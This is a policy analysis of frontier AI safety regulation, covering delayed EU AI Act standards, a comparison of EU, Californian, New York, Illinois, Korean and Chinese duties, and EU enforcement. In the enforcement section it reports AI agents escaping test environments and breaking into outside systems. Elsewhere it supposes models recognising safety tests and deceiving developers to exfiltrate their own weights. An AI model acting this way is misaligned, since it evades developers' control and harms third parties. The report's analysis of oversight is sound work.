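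The finding transfers only partly to AI. Cement and telephone exchanges are goods that pass through customs, while most people use AI models as a service. Engineers also know fairly well how concrete fails, and governments could choose from decades-old European construction standards. The risks of AI are much less certain, as Crum argues, and there are few European AI standards to choose from. Several African governments also haven't chosen yet, since bills in Kenya and Nigeria haven't passed. The preference for local variations is more likely to carry over, because Kazakhstan and Vietnam have already treated the AI Act similarly.

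### The AI Act's missing standards

The EU can spread its approach to AI through technical standards only once those standards exist. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed the April 2025 deadline. In June the Commission extended it to August, and according to the European Parliament they missed that deadline too.

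In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They told JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on any draft that the national bodies approved at the enquiry stage, when those bodies and the public can comment. JTC 21 would deal with the remaining comments in the next edition. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they promised the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

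One of the requested standards, EN 18286, is in place so far. It tells providers of high-risk AI systems how to organise quality management, from governance and documentation to control throughout a system's life. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when a Commission decision citing it applied, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was 41 months after the request, and the standard covers one of the ten areas requested. JTC 21 has published 18 documents, including competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, according to the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité.

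The risk management standard probably matters most for safety, but it is still a draft. The German public could comment on it until 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), so the final version is unlikely to appear by the end of 2026. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. JTC 21 now has until December 2027 to finish the standards before most companies need them.

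The faster process leaves less room for outsiders because it uses a smaller drafting group and one fewer vote. CEN and CENELEC insist that the enquiry stays open to everyone, and consumer and trade union organisations do take part in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency around this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

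The Commission hasn't asked for a standard for general-purpose models because it first wants to see how the Code of Practice works. Bertuzzi (2025) warned in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that companies might therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

The lack of a standard is not necessarily bad for frontier safety. Suppose the Commission had cited a standard in 2024 that required a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities, and models had since learned to recognise those tests. A developer that ran them would be presumed compliant, and the AI Office would have to prove that the developer fell short. Without a standard, the AI Office can ask for better tests straight away, but it needs enough skilled staff to know what to ask for. A regulator with few experts might do better with a mediocre standard if it can check that developers comply.

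The gap is a clearer loss for the EU abroad. A country that wants to regulate frontier models can't adopt a European standard for them, and JTC 21 has no text to offer ISO under the Vienna Agreement. No international standard on the subject exists either, so governments have nothing to start from under the WTO rule. The EU's experience in ISO, where its members hold many posts, is of little use here. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated a weaker European position for a different reason. They thought the United States and China would fight harder over AI standards because both increasingly saw them as a matter of national security.

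### Can voting bodies keep pace with frontier models?

Standards bodies work slowly because they consult so widely. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) extended the deadline for a planned standard on classifying AI systems' methods and capabilities by nine months, to April 2027, and only Britain objected. By comparison, the White House issued its order on testing unreleased models less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The chairs of the EU's Code drafted it in about ten months, without a vote by national standards bodies.

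*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that SC 42's process is likely to be too slow for AI and that most of its members lack the deep technical knowledge of the field that government safety institutes have. It calls bringing the institutes into SC 42 the easiest option to implement but the least able to keep up with AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a similar argument, that institutes could write standards faster than ISO and the IEC but might seem less legitimate. More than 250 experts from over 35 countries attend an SC 42 plenary, while only a small number of governments, mostly rich ones, have safety institutes.

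SC 42 has begun work on tests for recent models. InDiplomacy (2026) reported that Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, in April 2026. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. If the project takes three years, which is common for ISO standards, the standard will appear in 2029. A detailed list of attacks would be out of date by then. A procedure for planning an attack, recording the results and reporting them might still be useful, since these tasks change much more slowly than the models.

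Standards bodies are well suited to matters where countries mainly want to do the same thing, such as incident forms, but badly suited to deciding which AI capabilities are too dangerous to release, because that requires current evidence. Votes against a text can block it if they exceed a quarter of the total, so a standard that delays releases would need support from nearly all the countries with an interest in avoiding delay. A certificate for a management standard is easy to misread, because it shows that a company has procedures for handling risk, not that any particular model is safe.

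Standards writers can avoid some of the delay by referring to tests that others maintain. Two SC 42 standards on testing AI now refer to benchmarks from MLCommons, a consortium that develops them in the open. If a standard cites a benchmark without a date, the newest version applies as soon as the consortium releases it, without a vote by countries. This makes the standard more current, but it transfers part of the decision from national bodies to whoever maintains the benchmark. In AI, the maintainers will often work for the developers being tested, most of which are American.

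## How alike are the frontier safety rules of different jurisdictions?

No international standard for frontier models exists, so governments that want to regulate them have had to write their own rules. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all expect the biggest developers to adopt a safety framework and report serious incidents. The three American laws have nearly the same text. The European rules cover the same subjects but go further on most of them, while South Korea's are less extensive and China's deal mainly with content.

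The rules can impose different duties in the same case. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has five days to tell the EU that its model weights were stolen, but it may not have to tell any American state.

### The duties side by side

The table's European column combines the binding AI Act with the safety chapter of the voluntary Code. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act, according to the objectives in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The American columns come from three statutes: California's SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025); New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Legislature; and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

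| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea | China (generative AI measures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; no revenue test | Above 10^26; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | As California | As California | From 10^26, if the model is also highly advanced and could do broad harm | Public services, whatever their compute |
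| Safety framework | Full text to the AI Office, summary to the public | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 | Risk-management system; results go to the ministry | None for frontier risk |
| Evaluations | State-of-the-art tests before release | Company's own method; published summary | As California | As California | Risk assessment over the model's life | Security assessment, mostly of content |
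| Weight security | Protection against attackers of a stated strength | Company describes its practices | As California | As California, from 2028 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As New York | None in the Act | "Promptly", for illegal content and misuse |
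| Outside audit | Outside testers, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | None compulsory | None; the regulator reviews the service |
| Whistleblowers | General EU directive | Protected | Nothing in the Act | Protected | Nothing in the Act | Nothing in the measures |
| Use inside the company | Part of the risk assessment for models bound for the market | Summaries to the state, normally every three months | As California | As California | Nothing specific | Exempt |
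| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |
| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, partly 2028 | January 2026 | August 2023 |

The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, a 3 percent fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. South Korea's cap of 30 million won is about a fiftieth of California's. Its science ministry can fine a developer over its safety duties only if the developer has disobeyed an order to correct the problem, and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

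American penalties also don't apply to some of the companies that the laws cover. A developer above 10^26 FLOP but with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a basic report on each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But all three states let the attorney general seek these penalties only from large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine.

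### What the texts share

California, New York and Illinois require a large developer's framework to cover the same ten subjects in the same order, from thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the risks of using a model inside the company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a "core regulatory template" that Illinois became the third state to use. New York's law at first had its own definition of a large developer, but an amendment replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Small differences remain between the laws. For example, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while a Californian one must describe only how the company approaches it.

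The European Code covers most of the ten subjects and adds some that no state requires. For example, a signatory has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

The laws differ more on who gets to read this information, with the American states giving more to the public and the EU giving more to its regulator. The American states make developers publish the framework, with trade secrets and security details redacted. The Code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, but the AI Office receives the unredacted text within five business days. The Office also gets a report on each model with all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of what the model did in each test. Californian officials mostly see what the public sees, plus confidential summaries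 about internal use. In Illinois, even the audit reports reach the state with redactions.

Incident reports follow the same pattern. The three states ask for the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and, through the reporting form, whether the event involved internal use. A company that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Code requires regular updates and lists nine items to report, including the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A developer that filled in the European form would have nearly everything an American state requires, but a state report would leave out much of what the European form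 covers.

### A model between the thresholds

Suppose a company trains its first large model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to release it worldwide on 1 March 2027. That is three times the EU's training compute threshold and 30 percent of California's.

In Europe the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If it has signed the Code, it then has four weeks to settle its safety framework, but must finish by 15 February, two weeks before release. It must also complete a full risk assessment before release. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so testing should start by 1 February. The model report is due on release day, but a company acting in good faith may send a short interim report then and the full one by 22 March, 15 business days later.

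The company has no duties under the California, New York and Illinois laws, because it has never trained a frontier model as those laws define one. South Korea's safety duties don't apply either, since the government also set its compute threshold at 10^26. In China, compute is irrelevant. If the company wants to offer a chatbot to the mainland public and the service could influence public opinion, it needs the same assessment and registration as a company with a much smaller model.

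Whether the American rules apply can change after release. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the company used slightly more than another 7 × 10^25 FLOP on such training, the model would pass the threshold. The company would then become a frontier developer and have to publish a report before or when it released the new version.

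The European rules can be stricter for a company whose best model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP than for a larger rival that releases the same model as a cheaper version of its flagship. The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already assessed, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The larger company can then skip outside evaluation and the public summary of its model report. A newcomer can rarely use this exemption, because it would need inside knowledge of a comparable model.

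California's whistleblower section covers dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes, including those below 10^26. The law would therefore protect an employee of the larger rival who reports a serious danger from the small model, but not an employee of the newcomer who does the same.

Europe's lower threshold doesn't necessarily mean more safety. The Code's chairs warned that 10^25 may soon catch hundreds of models that are far from the frontier. Models of this size may well be exempt from the Code's security measures, which don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. California's legislators chose to spare companies behind the frontier and wrote that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models became dangerous. That could happen quickly, because training methods keep improving. By 1 January 2027, California's Department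 of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, taking into account similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

### Weights stolen on a Monday

Suppose a large American developer discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027 that outsiders have copied the weights of its best model, which it trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. By then the New York and Illinois laws are in force. As far as anyone knows, the theft has not yet hurt anybody.

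- **European Union, if the developer signed the Code.** The Code's text, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days, by Saturday 16 January. (The EU's general rule for counting deadlines would move this to Monday 18 January, but it may not apply to a voluntary code.) It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.
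- **European Union, if it did not sign.** The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out, covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. It doesn't mention stolen weights, so the developer could argue that it has nothing to report yet.
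- **California, New York and Illinois.** The developer has nothing to report. All three define a "critical safety incident" to include the theft of weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury".
- **South Korea.** The AI Basic Act requires a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents but sets no deadline for reporting one. A separate law on network security gives online service providers 24 hours to report a hack.
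- **China.** The generative AI measures require providers to stop illegal content or misuse and report it "promptly", according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), but they don't cover theft. General rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report the more serious ones. Whether this theft qualifies would depend on how officials graded it.

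Ordinary law may add duties elsewhere too, especially if the thieves took personal data or the developer is listed on a stock exchange.

On Thursday 14 January at noon, the developer learns that the thieves have used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient has died as a result. The American laws now apply. The developer must report to New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency by noon on Sunday 17 January. It has until Friday 29 January to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If more people are in imminent danger, all three states require the developer to warn the police or another suitable authority by noon on Friday 15 January.

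In the EU, a death must be reported within ten days, by Sunday 24 January. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital, and the hospital counts as critical infrastructure, the limit is two days, ending on Saturday 16 January. New York therefore has a shorter deadline than the EU when somebody dies, but the EU, through the Code, is the first to hear about the theft.

The states' 24-hour rule doesn't cover the days between Monday and Thursday, when thieves hold a dangerous model and might be about to use it. The rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, and a theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. Yet the states require a report without any injury if the model itself deceives its developer to get around the company's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher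 catastrophic risk. If a model smuggled out its own weights in this way, the developer could have to report it before anyone was hurt, unlike a theft by people.

California's legislators chose to create this gap. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists, among the late changes to SB 53, a narrower definition that counts some kinds of incident only if they cause harm. New York and Illinois then adopted California's wording, so this one amendment now determines when developers must report stolen weights in all three states.

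The amendment has some justification, because the definition also covers unauthorised access to weights, and officials could do little with a stream of reports about minor intrusions. But legislators could have excluded mere access and still covered theft. Once outsiders have a full copy, the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, and a warning is most useful before the first attack. California's whistleblower section partly makes up for the gap. An employee who works on such risks and reasonably believes that the theft creates a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe may tell the attorney general right away, and the company may not retaliate.

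### What counts as severe harm

The hospital case also shows that the laws cover different harms. In the three American states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

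The Code sets no threshold for deaths or monetary damage. It requires every signatory to assess four named risks and to search for others, which may include threats to public health, fundamental rights or democratic processes. Manipulation of large populations is on the European list but not on the American one, so under SB 53 alone, OpenAI could still leave persuasion out of its framework, as it did in 2025.

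The definitions also differ on cyber-attacks, the danger that has worried the US government most since April 2026. The Code covers models that make large attacks much easier for criminals to carry out. The states cover an attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, a case the Code deals with under loss of control. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack that did $2 billion of damage to a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside the states' definition because the gang was supervising the model, unless a court accepted that a model talked out of its safeguards was "evading the control" of its developer. A company could therefore satisfy all three statutes with a framework that paid little attention to human hackers.

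Chinese rules cover a different set of risks. The 2024 security requirements of TC260, the Chinese standards committee, list 31, including content that threatens state power or national unity, discrimination, breaches of business ethics, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Chinese guidance does cover loss of control and help with weapons, as earlier sections described, but the pre-release rules mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. They therefore overlap little with the other laws, although a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing explosives may serve the purposes of both.

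### Approval, audits and staff

None of the American or European texts requires a regulator's permission to release a model. In the EU, a developer may send its report to the AI Office on the day of release and need not wait for a reply. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a current "disclosure statement", but that document identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons and doesn't cover the safety of its models. The US federal government's power to hold back models comes from export law, not from any of the frontier statutes. In China, by contrast, the regulator can in practice hold back a chatbot that could influence public opinion until officials are satisfied with its security assessment.

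The rules also differ in what outsiders check. Under Illinois's audit rule, an auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes following its own framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Code instead requires outsiders to test what the model can do, unless one of its exceptions applies. After release, signatories must also give independent researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and may not normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. A company that promised little in its framework could therefore pass an Illinois audit with a dangerous model, while testing under the Code could reveal the danger even if the company's paperwork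 were in order.

California dropped an audit requirement from its law. An earlier draft, described by the California State Assembly, required yearly audits only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. New York's final law also has no audit requirement, and it has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

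The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover models that never go on sale. All three require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the schedule, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it. The EU's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, although the Code tells signatories to consider models they are only developing or using, and to test them lightly along the way. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own researchers would therefore have a clearer duty under California law than under EU law.

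California has the most detailed protections for staff who report dangers, but they cover only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, and legislators removed contractors from the bill. A protected employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation and the anonymous reporting channel but not these rules for lawsuits. A general EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. The Code's chairs considered this protection inadequate for AI and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel.

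### Keeping a promise and meeting a standard

The American statutes make companies do what they have promised, rather than setting a level of safety that every company has to reach. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks it. The law doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be.

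Suppose two companies build models that can help a novice make a biological weapon. One has promised never to release such a model, and the other has promised that its board will review the release. If both hold a board meeting and then release their models, only the first breaks Californian law, although the public faces the same danger from both.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also change promises that become inconvenient. California gives them 30 days to publish and justify a material change to a framework, so a company could loosen a rule, release the model, and explain the change a few weeks later. The ban on materially false or misleading statements and the embarrassment of publishing an obviously weak framework both limit how much a company can weaken its promises. Promises also have an advantage over fixed standards, since a company can improve its framework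 as testing methods improve, without waiting for a legislature. These laws probably do the most good at companies that had no framework or ignored the one they had.

The EU's Code lies between the two approaches. Signatories may proceed with a model only if its risks are "acceptable". Each company writes its own criteria for that, but it must define measurable tiers for the four main risks, add a safety margin and justify its limits to the AI Office. If the risks are not acceptable, it must hold back, restrict or recall the model as necessary. Evaluations must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond what developers generally accept as best practice. That standard rises with research, but "acceptable" and "appropriate" remain vague until the AI Office disputes a company's reading of them. The security measures come closest to a fixed level, because they describe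 how strong an attacker the company must withstand.

China has set the most exact thresholds, but they apply to content. Under TC260's 2024 requirements, testers put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it was supposed to answer. No Western frontier law contains a comparable figure for help with weapons or cyber-attacks. A 90 percent pass mark would make little sense for those risks, because a terrorist could get enough help from a model that failed one time in ten.

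The rules that have converged are those on developers' own safety commitments. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical duties to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU expects signatories to its code of practice to implement a framework covering much the same subjects. These similarities did not all arise independently, since New York and Illinois worked from California's law. South Korea's duty to assess and reduce risks over a model's life is broadly similar, but it does not require developers to publish a framework.

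Rules that set a required standard have not converged. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought that the Code might show which practices would shape global expectations. The Code was available to legislators when all three states settled their final texts, but none adopted its requirement to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, its requirement to defend against attackers of a stated strength, or its standard for evaluations.

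New York may be the first state to add more requirements. Its law lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting and publication rules without going back to the legislature. The office could ask for the information about stolen model weights that the statute leaves out. Its rules must serve the Act's purpose of safety and transparency, though, and the law does not clearly let it decide how safe a model has to be.

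## Can the EU make foreign frontier developers comply?

The EU can impose far larger fines than any other jurisdiction with frontier safety rules, but nearly all the developers it might fine are foreign. It could not fine them until 2 August 2026. The first four months of enforcement showed that American developers will answer questions from European regulators. By early December the Commission had not publicly ordered any of them to change a model or keep it off the market, so it is not yet known whether they would obey such an order.

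### Six steps, not always in order

The AI Office, which acts for the Commission, has roughly six tools:

1. It talks to the developer about how it assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice.
2. It requests information, such as technical documentation and reports on models.
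3. It demands access to a model and evaluates it, either itself or through independent experts.
4. It requires corrective measures, such as stronger safeguards.
5. It restricts sales of the model, or makes the developer withdraw or recall it.
6. It fines the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

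The Commission can fine a company well before step six. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, misleading the Commission or blocking an evaluation. If a developer offers commitments that would deal with a serious risk, the Commission can also make them legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases.

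In urgent cases the Commission can skip most of the steps. If a model threatens serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission may stop the model from going on sale before opening formal proceedings. This is the closest European equivalent to the American power to hold back a release, but it requires an apparent breach of a published law and applies only in the EU.

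### What inspectors may see

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules for inspections. Inspectors can ask for access to source code, model weights, and the infrastructure that runs the model. They can also ask to inspect and alter the system's state while they interact with it, and to have every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

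Such deep access matters because the safeguards on a model's public version can hide what the model is able to do. Testers who have the weights can remove those safeguards and test the model without them.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would record the inspectors' work, so that the developer can't read the test questions and prepare its next model for them. But without logs the developer can't check what happened to its model weights, its most valuable property, so the Commission has to be able to protect them at least as well as the developer does.

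The Commission may have difficulty finding outside experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, which may count against many of the people who know frontier models best. But it can directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Before any fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers can see the Commission's file.

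### Who signed the Code

Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code of Practice. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, has to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties some other way. Meta and the major Chinese developers have not signed the Code.

The Act binds all of these developers, whether or not they signed the Code. Christoph explains that under the Commission's guidelines, developers outside the Code can expect more requests and must supply more detail. But the first two companies the Commission publicly named were OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the full Code. They were named because their models had caused trouble.

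The Commission has also sent formal requests to several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), a news agency report. It has much less leverage over them. Chinese chatbots get very little of Europe's chatbot traffic, so losing the market would cost their makers little. A fine may also be hard to collect from a company with no European assets, although foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. And a withdrawal order can't remove the copies of open-weight models that Europeans have already downloaded.

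### The first letters

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required one.

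The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one, and can fine the company if it ignores that too.

More than 30 companies received letters, but most of the letters seem to have been about copyright. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the copyright letters went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. She said only some makers of the most advanced models got questions about safety, because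 the Commission was already in close contact with others. The Commission asked the companies it wrote to about safety how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Some reports date the requests to October, but at least some of the questions were probably in the August letters. In a speech on 14 October, quoted in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen listed security, outside evaluation and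 monitoring, the same topics she had described in August.

Uuk reports that in its follow-up questions in November, the Commission asked directly how many of these incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

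*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal proceedings could open in December or January. That timing would be normal for the Commission, which opened proceedings against X within months of its rules for very large online platforms taking effect in August 2023. None of its early cases under those rules led to a fine in the first year. On OpenAI and Anthropic, a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies.

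### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The companies' best defence is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. The tests' location outside Europe matters less because the Act has extraterritorial reach.

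An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this argument, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison doesn't settle much, because a laboratory that let a virus out would be liable under biosafety and negligence law, not for putting the virus on sale. The official's rule would also make enforcement depend on luck. If the same containment failure had reached only a server in Texas, the Commission could do nothing, although the developer would have been just as careless.

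Bloomberg's sources suggested a more promising argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess risks that may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. On this reading, a developer that sells a model in Europe is responsible for how it handled that model before the sale. The argument is weaker for a model never sold there. Mythos 5, one of the Anthropic models involved, has never been generally available.

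The Commission can avoid much of this dispute by asking about models already on sale. If a company's test environments leaked in July, the Commission can reasonably ask whether its safeguards for products sold to Europeans are any better. A fine for the escape itself would almost certainly be challenged in the EU's courts. If the Commission lost, its authority would begin only when a model reached the market, leaving the most dangerous stage of development to the American government.

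### The Mythos episode

The Commission tried to get access to a frontier model before it had any enforcement powers. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to vetted organisations because of its cyber capabilities. The Commission wanted access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

In early May, Anthropic declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the hearing that talks had not yet produced access and that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction in August. Thirty members of the Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA. OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its own new model through George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company.

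Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May. By 1 June Anthropic had agreed to admit ENISA to its testing programme, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the agency couldn't begin until the EU set up a secure way to use the model. On 12 June the US government's export order cut off foreign access. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, five months after the announcement. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

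The EU got what it asked for, and Anthropic agreed two months before anyone could fine it. This suggests the AI Act's upcoming powers helped. In May, a Commission spokesperson had said that once those powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed. But OpenAI's offer may have mattered as much, since it made Anthropic look uncooperative and gave Europe an alternative. The Commission hasn't said which explanation is right, and Anthropic declined to comment.

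The EU's own preparations and the American order caused some of the five-month delay, so its length overstates Anthropic's reluctance. ENISA also got narrower access than an inspection would give. It may use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, and it didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. The AI Office didn't use its power to evaluate a model, so the episode is evidence about bargaining between the EU and a developer and only weak evidence about the law.

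Persuading the developer may not be enough. The American order barred even Anthropic's employees outside the United States from using the model. If Washington repeated such an order and the Commission then demanded the weights, the developer would have to disobey one of them. It would probably obey Washington, because US officers could enforce the order at its headquarters.

### Enough staff to check?

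The published staff figures look contradictory because they count different groups:

- Virkkunen told the Parliament in June that the whole AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.
- Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety unit and the compliance unit together, and expects about 40 more posts in 2027.
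- McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports 38 additional people to monitor AI companies, announced at the end of July.
- The Next Web writes that enforcement began with a team of 36, which may be roughly the same group.

If the Commission fills the new posts, the two units will have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Code's chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit, which has fewer than half that many.

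The staffing numbers are less alarming compared with the number of developers. About a dozen companies are above the compute threshold, so the safety unit has at least three people for each. The office has also recruited from Google and from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Since that article appeared, the office has filled the vacant post of lead scientific adviser with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. A few dozen good specialists can read a dozen companies' reports, but they would struggle to evaluate several frontier models at once, especially if they also had to fight a court case.

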